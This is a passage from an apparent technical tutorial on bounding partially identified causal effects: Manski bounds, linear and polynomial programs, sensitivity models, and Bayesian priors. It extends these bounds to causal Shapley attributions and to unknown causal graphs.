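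Another way to narrow the range is to find an instrument, something that influences who takes the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) gives an example in which a random offer encourages people to enrol in a programme. From Bellot's figures, 38% of people without an offer enrol, compared with 67% of those with one. Manski's calculation puts the success rate if everyone enrolled between 0.113 and 0.734 for people without an offer, and between 0.283 and 0.615 for people with one. Because the offers were random, the true rate is the same for both groups, so it must lie in both ranges, which means between 0.283 and 0.615.

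Bounds on an average effect can also leave out useful information that is in the data. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that two datasets may give the same bounds even though one shows a clear benefit for the people whom the offer persuades to enrol and the other shows no benefit for anyone. It recommends reporting the effect on those people alongside the bounds.

### Response types and linear programming

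Deriving bounds by hand gets harder as the causal graph grows. In the 1990s, Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl turned the task into one a computer can do. They started from the fact that a hidden cause, however complicated, can only determine how each person would respond to the treatment. With a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, there are four possible responses, called response types.

| Response type | Without the course | With the course | Share when the effect is smallest | Share when the effect is largest |
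|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repays | Repays | Repays | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Never repays | Defaults | Defaults | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Helped | Defaults | Repays | 0 | 0.70 |
| Harmed | Repays | Defaults | 0.30 | 0 |

Let $a$, $n$, $h$ and $d$ be the shares of borrowers who always repay, never repay, are helped and are harmed. Add a subscript 1 for those who took the course and 0 for those who didn't, which makes eight unknowns. A taker who repaid must either always repay or be helped by the course, and similar reasoning applies to the other three combinations in the records:

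$$a_1+h_1=0.35,\quad n_1+d_1=0.15,\quad a_0+d_0=0.15,\quad n_0+h_0=0.35.$$

The average effect is $(h_1+h_0)-(d_1+d_0)$. We want its smallest and largest values, given these four equations and that no share can be negative. Finding them is a linear program, because the unknowns are only added or subtracted. Standard solvers find the exact optimum quickly. Here the smallest value is −0.30 and the largest is 0.70, as before, and the table shows a population that produces each.

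The method becomes more useful with further assumptions or data. Assuming monotonicity sets $d_1$ and $d_0$ to zero. If the programme is offered at random, there are also four ways of responding to the offer: enrol regardless, never enrol, enrol only with an offer, or enrol only without one. Combining these with the four responses to the programme gives 16 unknown shares. Because the offers were random, the groups with and without an offer contain the same mixture of types, and each group's records give four equations.

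If no set of shares satisfies all the equations, the assumptions contradict the data. Suppose the analyst in Bellot's example assumes that an offer never deters anyone from enrolling. Anyone who stays out despite an offer would then also stay out without one, so the share of people who stay out and succeed could not be higher with an offer than without one. But it is 17.5% with an offer and 15.4% without. Cooper, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs*, reanalysed a published study of bombing campaigns in Vietnam and found that its data contradicted the assumption that its instrument affected the outcome only through the bombing. Many researchers regard that assumption as untestable.

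The causal graph can greatly narrow a range. In another of Bellot's examples, a treatment affects an outcome only through an intermediate variable, as a course might affect repayment only through savings. A hidden cause influences both who takes the course and who saves, but does not directly influence repayment. The effect of the course on the chance of having high savings lies between −0.40 and 0.60, a Manski range of width 1. High savings raise the repayment rate by 20 points, from 40% to 60%, so the effect of the course on repayment lies between −0.08 and 0.12. If the hidden cause might also influence repayment directly, the same data give a wider range, from −0.48 to 0.52.

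The main difficulty with the method is the number of response types. A yes-or-no outcome with ten yes-or-no causes has $2^{1024}$ of them, because each of the 1,024 combinations of causes could lead to either outcome. Even with a single treatment, the program is large when the variables have many values. If the treatment and the outcome have $n$ values each, Balke's program has $n^n\cdot n$ unknowns, or 100 billion when $n$ is 10. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) gives a smaller program with the same optimum. It has at most $2^k n^2$ unknowns, where $k$ is the number of hypothetical outcomes in the question, or at most 400 when $n$ is 10 and $k$ is 2.

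### The range that remains after a perfect experiment

Suppose the bank had assigned the course at random and found the same repayment rates, 70% with it and 30% without. The average effect is then exactly 0.40. But the experiment doesn't determine $h$, the share of borrowers who repay only because of the course, as in the earlier example of budgeting advice that left the repayment rate unchanged. Pearl calls $h$ the probability of necessity and sufficiency, because for these borrowers the course is both necessary and sufficient for repayment.

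The experiment supplies only two equations, $a+h=0.7$ and $a+d=0.3$. The share who always repay can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.3, and $h=0.7-a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.7. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, which first appeared in 2000, give the general formula. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the success rates with and without the treatment,

$$\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)\;\le\;h\;\le\;\min(p_1,\;1-p_0).$$

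They found the formula with Balke's software, which solves the linear program symbolically. It lists the corners of a related geometric shape and returns an expression that works for any data. Because the optimisation covers every possible causal model, the bounds are sharp. If the course never harms anyone, $d$ is zero and $h$ is exactly 0.4.

Courts face a related question when they ask how likely it is that a particular person who was exposed to a chemical and fell ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, this probability is at least $1-p_0/p_1$. In the bank's experiment, the probability that a borrower who took the course and repaid would have defaulted without it is therefore between 0.57 and 1. Courts have often required that exposure more than double the risk, which guarantees that the probability exceeds one half. Tian and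 Pearl call this rule conservative because the true probability may be higher than the lower bound.

Ordinary records can narrow the range that an experiment leaves. Suppose that before the experiment, borrowers chose for themselves whether to take the course. Half took it, and 90% of the takers but only 10% of the others repaid. A borrower whom the course harms would default if she took it and repay if she didn't. Only 10% of the borrowers in these records either took the course and defaulted or skipped it and repaid, so the course harms at most 10% of them. Combined with the experiment's result that $h-d=0.4$, this puts $h$ between 0.4 and 0.5, a narrower range than either source of data gives alone.

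Recent work extends these formulas. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives bounds for treatments and outcomes that can take many values, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to narrow the range when the analyst knows only part of the causal graph.

### When the program is no longer linear

In the example where the course works through savings, suppose we ask for the share of borrowers who repay only because of the course. There are two ways to be such a borrower. The course may raise her savings, and high savings may cause her to repay, or it may lower her savings, and low savings may cause her to repay. The hidden influences on savings and on repayment are independent, so we multiply:

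$$h=h_W h_Y+d_W d_Y.$$

Here $h_W$ and $d_W$ are the shares of borrowers whose savings the course raises and lowers, and $h_Y$ and $d_Y$ are the shares for whom high savings cause repayment and default. All four are unknown, so the program now contains products of unknowns, which a linear solver can't handle. This case is small enough to solve by hand. The largest possible values are 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, and they can occur together, so $h$ is at most $0.36+0.16=0.52$. Its smallest possible value is zero.

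Bellot works out when an analyst can avoid such products. For graphs in which each group of variables linked by hidden causes has at most two of those causes, Bellot gives conditions, checkable on the graph, that hold exactly when a single linear program returns the sharp bounds. The accompanying software package, partialid, uses the linear program where it can and slower methods elsewhere.

Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024) show in *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* that essentially every bounding problem with discrete variables reduces to a polynomial program, in which the unknown shares may be multiplied together. The user supplies a causal graph, an estimand, any further assumptions and the available data, which may be incomplete or contain errors. Their software, autobounds, returns sharp bounds, or a single value if only one is possible.

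Polynomial programs are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them quickly. Unlike linear programs, they also carry the risk that an ordinary optimiser will report too narrow a range. The optimiser tries one causal model after another and keeps the most extreme effect it finds, so if it stops too early, the range leaves out some possible values and may exclude the true effect.

Autobounds avoids this by also calculating a value that no model's effect can exceed. It divides the space of possible shares into regions and replaces the polynomial in each region with a simpler function that is easy to maximise and never falls below the original. If the simpler function's maximum in a region is lower than an effect that some model has already achieved, the region can't contain the upper bound, and the software discards it. It then subdivides the remaining regions and repeats. If a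 user stops when the software has found a model with an effect of 0.50 and shown that no model exceeds 0.55, the reported upper bound is 0.55, which is guaranteed to be valid and is at most 0.05 too high. Duarte and colleagues report that their own test problems took only seconds to solve completely. In larger problems, according to *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026), the computation required can grow rapidly with the number of variables and categories, and the search may not converge.

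Several tools now let non-specialists use these methods. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) examines autobounds and causaloptim, a package that derives formulas for linear problems. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) adds each possible experiment's result to the polynomial program as another equation, so an analyst can work out in advance how much an experiment could narrow the range.

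Neural networks can replace the list of response types. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, fit neural networks to the data much as Parafita and colleagues do, but add a second term to the training objective that pushes the causal effect up or down. The method searches for the largest and smallest effects among models that fit the data, so incomplete training can miss these extremes and produce a range that is too narrow. Rahman and colleagues describe their results as approximate.

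### Limiting the strength of hidden causes

Manski's bounds allow a hidden cause to be as strong as the data permit, while a single value usually requires that there be none. Sensitivity models cover the cases in between. A widely used one, the marginal sensitivity model, comes from a 2006 paper by Zhiqiang Tan, and Marmarelis, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2024), in *Ensembled Prediction Intervals for Causal Outcomes Under Hidden Confounding*, set out its formula. Let $e$ be the share of people who take the treatment, and let $e(y)$ be that share among people whose outcome under a given treatment would be $y$. The model limits the ratio of the corresponding odds to a factor $\Gamma$:

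$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{e(y)/(1-e(y))}{e/(1-e)}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

In the example where borrowers chose for themselves, $e$ is one half. If $\Gamma=2$, between one third and two thirds of the borrowers who would default with the course must have taken it. Of all borrowers, 15% took it and defaulted. If they are two thirds of those who would default with the course, 22.5% of borrowers would default with it, and if they are one third, 45% would. The repayment rate with the course is therefore between 0.55 and 0.775. By the same reasoning, the repayment rate without it is between 0.225 and 0.45, so the effect is between 0.10 and 0.55.

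| Limit $\Gamma$ | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden common cause) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 0.60 |
| No limit | −0.30 | 0.70 |

The right value of $\Gamma$ cannot be determined from the data, so analysts often report the value at which the conclusion changes. Here the lower bound reaches zero when $\Gamma$ is about 2.33. To doubt that the course helps, one would have to believe in a hidden cause at least that strong. The calculation takes little compute, and Bellot shows that adding limits of this kind to a linear program does not make it harder to solve.

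The same approach works for other assumptions. Cooper and colleagues reanalysed a study that had concluded that voting is habit-forming. The study used random encouragement to vote as an instrument, assuming that the encouragement affected later voting only by getting people to vote the first time. When Cooper and colleagues allowed for even a slight direct effect of the encouragement on later voting, the data no longer supported the conclusion.

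Researchers disagree about whether a number like $\Gamma$ needs an interpretation. Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, describe the view that it is enough that the basic assumption may be false for some reason. But they argue that analysts must understand what a violation represents to judge how plausible it is. Their model limits the number of hidden types of people in the population, such as people with different skill levels.

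They apply it to well-known data on a job training programme. A standard regression that allows for selection gives an effect of about 0.07. The data are compatible with two, three or four hidden types. If there are two, the effect is either 0.28 or 0.56, depending on which type among the trained corresponds to which among the untrained. With three or four, the range is as wide as a version of Manski's bounds, so allowing a third type removes all the narrowing gained by limiting the number to two. The number of types is easier to discuss than an odds ratio, but the method must also assume a distribution of outcomes within each type, which is normal in the basic version.

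### Continuous outcomes

Manski's bounds also apply to outcomes such as savings, as long as the outcome has a known minimum and maximum. If savings must lie between 0 and 50,000 dollars, the range for the average effect of a treatment that people either take or don't is 50,000 dollars wide. If there is no maximum, the unobserved savings of a few people could be arbitrarily large, so the data place no upper limit on the average.

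The median is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean. Suppose that 80% of borrowers take the course and we want to know the median savings if everyone took it. If the other 20% would all have less than the median, the median is the 37.5th percentile of the takers' savings. If they would all have more, it is the 62.5th percentile. These limits hold however large or small the others' savings would be.

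Combining bounds that are each sharp may give only outer bounds on a whole distribution. In an example from Molinari, we observe outcomes for two thirds of a population, and these are spread evenly from 0 to 3. We can put sharp bounds on the share of people below each value separately, but a distribution can satisfy all of these bounds and still be impossible. One such distribution places only a ninth of the population between 1 and 2, although the people we observe in that interval already make up two ninths.

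Cooper and colleagues extend autobounds to continuous outcomes by dividing the outcome into increasingly fine bins, as one approximates the area under a curve with rectangles. They design the approximation to be conservative, so coarse bins should give a range that is too wide rather than too narrow. Finer bins create more categories, which adds response types and makes the program slower.

Marmarelis and colleagues bound an individual's outcome instead of an average. They train many predictive models on the same data and combine their predictions in a weighted mixture. The marginal sensitivity model limits how far each weight can move. To find the upper end of the interval, an algorithm shifts weight towards the models that predict high outcomes, as far as those limits allow, and it does the reverse for the lower end. In three benchmarks, their intervals were narrower than those of competing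 methods with similar coverage. However, their guarantee depends on the assumption that one of these predictive models could have generated the true outcome, and they acknowledge that it is less general than the guarantees of competing methods.

### Confidence regions for an identified set

The calculations so far have treated the observed shares as exact, but in a finite sample the shares are estimates, and so are the end points of the range. In the example where borrowers chose for themselves whether to take the course, 30% either took it and defaulted or skipped it and repaid. The lower end point is minus this share, or −0.30, and the upper end point is 1 minus this share, or 0.70. In a sample of 400, the share's 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, so a confidence region for the whole range runs from about −0.345 to 0.745.

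The region just given contains the entire identified set in 95% of samples. An analyst who only wants it to contain the true effect in 95% of samples can use a narrower region, with a margin of about 3.8 points instead of 4.5. The range is so wide that the true effect can't be near both ends, so only an error at one end could make the region miss it.

Other bounds are harder to handle because they are the largest or smallest of several quantities. Suppose a lower bound is the larger of two rates, both truly 0.28. If the sample estimates are 0.26 and 0.30, the method uses 0.30. The larger estimate is usually one that chance has pushed up, so the estimated range tends to be too narrow. The bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly redrawing the data, can then give regions that miss the truth too often. Cooper and colleagues instead recalculate the bounds on many smaller subsamples.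 In simulations, this reduced the part of the width due to sampling error by a factor of 3.8 to 7.1 compared with the original autobounds procedure, which was very conservative.

Rahman and colleagues separate the values that more data might exclude from those that more data almost certainly won't. They calculate the identified set for every distribution reasonably compatible with the sample. Values that belong to all of these sets will, with high probability, remain possible however many more records are collected. With the margin for 400 borrowers, these are the effects between about −0.255 and 0.655. More records of the same kind could exclude only the values in the narrow ranges on either side.

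### Bayesian priors

A Bayesian analyst can avoid reporting a range. She starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what she believes before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior distribution. For most quantities, enough data will outweigh the prior. For a partially identified quantity, enough data will rule out values outside the bounds, but the prior will still affect how probable each value within them is.

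Return to the randomised experiment with repayment rates of 70% and 30%. The share of borrowers whom the course helps is $0.4+d$, where $d$ is the share whom it harms and can be anything from 0 to 0.3. Every value of $d$ in that range makes the experimental results equally likely, so the results give no reason to prefer one value to another. In a very large sample, the posterior for $d$ is simply the prior for $d$ among populations with these two repayment rates:

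$$p(d\mid\text{data})\;\to\;p(d\mid p_1=0.7,\;p_0=0.3).$$

If the analyst's prior treats every mixture of the four response types as equally likely, the posterior spreads $d$ evenly from 0 to 0.3, and the expected share of borrowers helped is 0.55. Another analyst, who thinks harm is unlikely, might use a prior that falls linearly from a peak at $d=0$ to zero at $d=0.3$, which gives an expected share of 0.50. The first analyst puts the probability that the share exceeds 0.55 at 50%, and the second puts it at 25%. A third might assume that whether a person would repay with the course is independent of whether she would repay without it, which gives a share of exactly $0.7\times0.7=0.49$, with no uncertainty. Adding another million borrowers to the experiment would not bring the three analysts' answers closer together.

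The even prior gives a 95% posterior interval of about 0.41 to 0.69. This is narrower than the identified set of 0.40 to 0.70, so it leaves out some values that fit the data perfectly. A confidence region for the identified set extends slightly beyond the set instead. A reader who sees only the posterior can't tell that its limits come from the experiment and its shape from the prior.

A prior can still be useful. If earlier research suggests that budgeting courses rarely cause anyone to default, a prior is a natural way to include that knowledge, and it can express degrees of belief that a strict monotonicity assumption can't. But the analyst should report the identified set next to the posterior, and ideally the results under other priors too. Marmarelis and colleagues keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate. They represent the uncertainty from a finite sample with a collection of models,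 which can come from a Bayesian posterior, and handle hidden common causes with explicit limits on the weights instead of a prior.

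## Turning bounds on causal effects into bounds on attributions

When a hidden common cause or an unknown causal graph leaves some expected outputs undetermined, a causal attribution may also have a range of possible values. Finding that range takes more care than bounding a single effect, because the same causal facts affect many of the expected outputs at once.

### From expected outputs to an attribution

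Game theorists call a set of players a coalition, so $v(S)$ is the coalition value of the features in $S$. Suppose an analyst has shown that each coalition value lies between a lower limit $L(S)$ and an upper limit $U(S)$. Shapley's rule adds the values of coalitions that contain feature $i$ and subtracts the values of those that don't. The attribution can therefore be no smaller than the result of giving the first group their lower limits and the second group their upper limits, and the reverse choice gives a ceiling:

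$$\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_S\,[L(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)]\;\le\;\phi_i\;\le\;\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_S\,[U(S\cup\{i\})-L(S)].$$

Here $w_S$ is the fraction $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$ from Shapley's formula. When the analyst is explaining a model's prediction, $v(\varnothing)$ and $v(N)$ are never in doubt.

Return to the loan applicant with a high income and low savings, who scores 40 when the average is 53. Her causal attributions of +12 for income and −25 for savings assumed that income influences savings and that the two have no hidden common cause. Now suppose that parents' wealth may influence both. Half of all applicants have a high income, and 80% of those have high savings. Nobody knows how many of the other half would have high savings if their income were high. If everyone had a high income, the share with high savings could therefore be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. The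 model gives high earners 80 points with high savings and 40 without, so the coalition value for income lies between 56 and 76. The coalition value for savings is still 35, because savings do not influence income. The attribution to income is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(v(\text{income})-53)+(40-35)\bigr],$$

which lies between +4 and +14. These bounds are sharp, since only one coalition value is in doubt and every value in its range is possible.

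Suppose the bank is also unsure of the causal direction, and savings may influence income instead. If they do, the coalition value for income is 60, and the one for savings is uncertain. Among applicants with low savings, 20% have a high income, so if everyone had low savings, between 10% and 60% would have a high income. The expected score would be between 31 and 36.

| Causal graph (parents' wealth may influence both) | $v(\text{income})$ | $v(\text{savings})$ | Attribution to income | Attribution to savings |
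|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income influences savings | 56 to 76 | 35 | 4 to 14 | −27 to −17 |
| Savings influence income | 60 | 31 to 36 | 5.5 to 8 | −21 to −18.5 |
| Either graph, sharp bounds | | | 4 to 14 | −27 to −17 |
| Either graph, end points combined | 56 to 76 | 31 to 36 | 3.5 to 16 | −29 to −16.5 |

The last row applies the inequality above and gives a range that is valid but too wide. An attribution of 16 would require income to influence savings (for a coalition value of 76) and savings to influence income (for a coalition value of 31), but no graph without cycles allows both.

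Having more features doesn't narrow the ranges of the attributions. If every undetermined coalition value has a range of width $w$, combining the end points gives each attribution a range of width $2w(1-1/n)$. With ten features and coalition values whose ranges are 10 points wide, that is 18 points. This calculation puts every coalition value at its least favourable end, so errors don't cancel out as they usually do in an average.

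### One optimisation over all causal models

For sharp bounds, all the coalition values must come from the same causal model. Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of causal models that satisfy the analyst's assumptions and reproduce the distribution of the data, and let $v_M$ be the value function under model $M$. The sharp lower bound is

$$\min_{M\in\mathcal M}\;\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_S\,\bigl[v_M(S\cup\{i\})-v_M(S)\bigr],$$

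and the upper bound is the maximum of the same expression. The analyst calculates the whole attribution under each model and only then looks for the extremes, whereas combining end points looks for the extremes of each coalition value first.

For discrete features, the response types that Balke and Pearl used to bound a treatment effect can also be used to bound attributions. If each coalition value is a weighted sum of the shares of response types, so is the attribution, and a linear program finds each bound. If the coalition values contain products of shares, so does the attribution, and finding each bound becomes a polynomial program of the kind autobounds was built to solve. Each feature needs two optimisations, one for each end of its range, instead of two for every coalition. But the expression to optimise can have up to $2^n$ terms, and the number of response types grows even faster,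 so computing sharp bounds exactly is realistic only for a small number of features. With more features, an analyst can combine the end points of the coalition values' ranges instead and describe the results as outer bounds.

### How the attributions constrain one another

In the table above, +14 for income and −17 for savings are each possible, but not together, because they sum to −3 and the efficiency axiom requires a sum of −13. If income gets +14, savings must get −27. The possible pairs of income and savings attributions lie on the line segment from (+4, −17) to (+14, −27), so an explanation that gives two separate ranges leaves out that each attribution determines the other.

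Because of this connection, evidence about one feature can also narrow the range for another. Suppose the bank learns that parents' wealth can only make the link between income and savings look stronger than it is. Then the true effect of income on savings is no larger than it appears in the records, so the coalition value for income is at most 72 and its attribution is at most 12. The attribution to savings is therefore at least −25, even though the bank has learned nothing new about how savings affect the score.

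Efficiency alone doesn't tighten combined end points. Each end point comes from a complete list of coalition values, and Shapley's rule makes the attributions sum to the total for any such list, including one that no causal model could produce. Efficiency is also less useful when the analyst explains an outcome in the world, because the total may be undetermined. In the one-feature example from Witter and colleagues, the feature receives the whole total, which can be any number.

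### Ranking features when their ranges overlap

Many readers look at attributions only to see which feature matters most. If the ranges for two features don't overlap, their order is certain. The order can also be certain when the ranges overlap, because both attributions may depend on the same unknown quantity. Suppose three attributions are $0.3 + t/2$, $0.2 + t/2$ and $0.5 - t$, which sum to 1, and $t$ is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.4. The first attribution ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 and the second from 0.2 to 0.4, but the first is always larger by 0.1.

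| Feature | Attribution | $t=0$ | $t=0.2$ | $t=0.4$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $t$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| B | $t+0.1$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| C | $0.9-2t$ | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The ranges for A and B overlap from 0.1 to 0.4, but B's attribution is always exactly 0.1 higher than A's, so B ranks above A. C could rank first, second or last, because its attribution minus B's can be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

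To find out what is certain about the order of two features, the analyst should bound the difference between their attributions. From Shapley's formula, this difference is

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr].$$

The difference between the two attributions does not depend on the values of coalitions that contain both features or neither. An analyst can therefore be very unsure about those values, and so about both attributions, and still be certain which attribution is larger. With only two features, the difference is $v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})$. As before, sharp bounds come from optimising the whole expression over $\mathcal M$.

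### The Gaussian example with a hidden common cause

The bank's bounds are finite because its scores run from 0 to 100. Normally distributed features have no such limits. In the earlier example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the model is $f=x_2$. When both features equal 1, the attributions are $b/2$ and $1-b/2$, where $b$ is the average of $X_2$ after someone sets $X_1$ to 1. As noted earlier, $b$ can be any number if $X_1$ influences $X_2$ and a hidden variable $U$ may influence both. To see why, let $U$ and $E$ be independent standard normal variables. The equations

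$$X_1=U,\qquad X_2=bX_1+(0.8-b)\,U+0.6E$$

reproduce the data for every real number $b$. In the records $X_1$ and $U$ are equal, so $b$ cancels and $X_2=0.8X_1+0.6E$, which has variance 1 and the right correlation. Setting $X_1$ to 1 leaves $U$ at its average of 0, so the average of $X_2$ becomes $b$.

In these equations $U$ determines $X_1$ completely, which is an extreme case. Suppose instead that all effects are linear and that $U$ accounts for a share $r$ of the variance of $X_1$, with the rest coming from independent chance. To keep the correlation at 0.8 when the true effect is $b$, $U$ must make up the difference through its own effect on $X_2$. The further $b$ is from 0.8, the more variance this adds to $X_2$, whose total is fixed at 1. Working through the algebra gives

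$$|b-0.8|\;\le\;0.6\sqrt{\frac{r}{1-r}}.$$

| Share of the variance of $X_1$ due to $U$ | Effect $b$ | Attribution to $X_1$ | Attribution to $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 20% | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.25 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.2 to 1.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| 80% | −0.4 to 2.0 | −0.2 to 1.0 | 0 to 1.2 |
| No limit | Any number | Any number | Any number |

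The difference between the attributions is $1-b$, so $X_2$ ranks above $X_1$ whenever $b$ is below 1. If $U$ accounts for less than 10% of the variance of $X_1$, that order is certain.

An analyst might prefer an assumption about direction to one about strength. Suppose $X_1$ can only raise $X_2$, and $U$ moves both features in the same direction. This is easy to defend for income and savings, since a higher income helps people save and wealthy parents raise both. Both $b$ and $0.8-b$ must then be at least zero, so $b$ lies between 0 and 0.8, and the attribution to $X_1$ lies between 0 and 0.4. The two ends of the range are the values that the simpler structures gave. The data supply the 0.8, but they would not give a range without the assumption.

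### Unknown graphs and Markov equivalence

When the analyst doesn't know the graph but assumes there are no hidden common causes, the data can rule out some graphs. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009) developed a method for this situation in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*. They wanted to know which genes affect how much riboflavin (vitamin B2) a bacterium produces, but they had only measurements of gene activity and production, and no data from switching genes off.

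In one of their examples, $X_2$ influences both $X_1$ and $X_3$, and the outcome is $Y=X_1+X_3$ plus noise. All three features have variance 1, and $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the others. $X_1$ and $X_3$ are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of $X_2$. A chain of influence from $X_1$ through $X_2$ to $X_3$, or the reverse, would produce the same pattern. The data do rule out a graph in which $X_1$ and $X_3$ both point to $X_2$ with no arrow between them (a v-structure), because $X_1$ and $X_3$ would then be uncorrelated.

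Graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences, which happens when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures. Software represents an equivalence class as a single graph, called a CPDAG, with arrows for edges that have the same direction in every graph in the class and plain lines for edges whose direction varies. Learning the CPDAG requires a further assumption, called faithfulness, that variables are independent only where the true graph implies it and never because two effects happen to cancel.

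Maathuis and colleagues calculate a feature's effect on the outcome under every graph in the class and keep the whole list. Their method is called IDA, for "intervention calculus when the DAG is absent" (a DAG is a causal graph without cycles). With normally distributed variables, each effect is the feature's coefficient in a regression of the outcome on the feature and its parents. Because only the parents matter, IDA can work through the possible sets of parents instead of listing every graph, which makes it fast enough for data on thousands of genes. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) notes that, under the method's assumptions and with enough data, one of the graphs is the true one.

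A model trained on plenty of data from this example would learn $f=x_1+x_3$. Its average prediction is 0, and it predicts 2 for a case where all three features equal 1. We can calculate the effects that IDA would output and the causal Shapley values.

| Graph | Effects of $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$ on $Y$ | Attribution to $X_1$ | Attribution to $X_2$ | Attribution to $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1\leftarrow X_2\rightarrow X_3$ | 1, 1.6, 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
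| $X_1\rightarrow X_2\rightarrow X_3$ | 1.64, 0.8, 1 | 1.21 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| $X_1\leftarrow X_2\leftarrow X_3$ | 1, 0.8, 1.64 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 1.21 |

The figure for $X_2$ in the first graph is an average over all the orders in which the features can be fixed. Fixing $X_2$ first raises the expected output by 1.6, because both other features respond. Fixing it second raises the output by 0.8, because only one feature is left to respond, and fixing it last adds nothing. The average is 0.8, although the model doesn't use $X_2$.

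The effects in the second column are the coalition values for single features. Computing attributions also requires the values for pairs of features, which the original IDA doesn't provide. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) extends the method to interventions on several variables at once.

Maathuis and colleagues point out that a full table of effects shows which ones belong to the same graph, while separate lists for each feature lose this information. No graph gives both $X_1$ and $X_3$ an effect of 1.64, but the lists alone don't rule this out. Combining the extreme coalition values here would give $X_2$ an attribution between 0.05 and 0.80, although no graph gives it less than 0.29. Keeping the table's rows intact avoids this, for the same reason that an optimisation should use one causal model at a time.

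The lists are still informative. Every effect of $X_2$ in the table is at least 0.8, so changing $X_2$ would change the outcome whichever graph is correct. Maathuis and colleagues rank genes by the smallest absolute effect on each list, which suits a laboratory that can test only a few genes and wants ones that matter under every graph. An applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her might care just as much about the largest effect.

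If we know from outside the data that $X_1$ influences $X_2$, then $X_3$ cannot also influence $X_2$, since that would create the v-structure that the data rule out. Only the second graph remains, and it determines all three attributions. The survey *Data-Driven Causal Effect Estimation Based on Graphical Causal Modelling* (2022) similarly finds that knowing the direction of some edges can greatly reduce the uncertainty in estimated effects.

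The learned graph may be wrong. *A practical guide to causal discovery with cohort data* (2021) suggests using the smallest and largest IDA effects as bounds, but warns that a common implementation, in the R package pcalg, returns an error if the graph isn't valid. The user must then edit the graph by hand until it is valid. The resulting bounds depend on those edits as well as on the data, so an analyst should report the edits.

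### How Causal SHAP handles undirected edges

*Causal SHAP* also starts with causal discovery, but it returns a single attribution for each feature. It learns a graph with the PC algorithm, a standard method whose output may contain undirected edges, and estimates the strength of each edge with IDA. Where IDA gives several possible effects, the method takes their mean. It multiplies the edge strengths along each path from a feature to the outcome, adds up the products, and uses the sums to weight the features' Shapley values. Finally, it rescales the attributions so that they add up correctly.

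In the three-feature example, the effect of $X_1$ on $X_2$ is 0.8 in the second graph and 0 in the other two, so its mean over the three graphs is about 0.27. That figure is wrong under every graph in the class. A reader of the final attribution could not tell that it combines incompatible graphs.

The method also has to draw random values for the features it hasn't fixed, and it draws each one given its parents, so every edge needs a direction. The paper describes drawing features in causal order but does not explain how the method chooses directions for edges that the PC algorithm leaves undirected. According to its documentation, the accompanying software, *Fast Causal SHAP*, leaves this decision to the user, who must supply a list of directed pairs with one mean effect for each.

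Even with a known graph, the weighting changes what the method measures. If the first graph in the table is correct, the three causal Shapley values are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.60, but the formulas in *Causal SHAP* give about 0.48, 1.03 and 0.48. A range for causal Shapley values therefore would not be a range for this method's output.

The experiments do not test the undirected case. In the paper's two artificial datasets, v-structures determine the direction of every edge. In one, smoking and stress independently influence both coffee drinking and the risk of lung cancer. *Causal SHAP* correctly gives coffee an attribution of zero, while a standard version of SHAP gives it 1.95. On two medical datasets whose true graphs are unknown, the researchers added features in order of importance and measured how quickly a model's predictions improved. *Causal SHAP* scored 0.8594 on the first dataset and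 the best competing method 0.8589, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. This test measures how useful a ranking is for prediction, and several graphs could score equally well on it. The paper lists combining several possible graphs and allowing for hidden variables as future work.

### Graphs that allow for hidden variables

If hidden common causes are possible, the equivalence class becomes much larger. Researchers represent it with a partial ancestral graph, or PAG. As *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) explains, each end of an edge in a PAG has an arrowhead, a tail or a circle. An arrowhead or tail means that every graph in the class has that mark there, and a circle means that the graphs differ.
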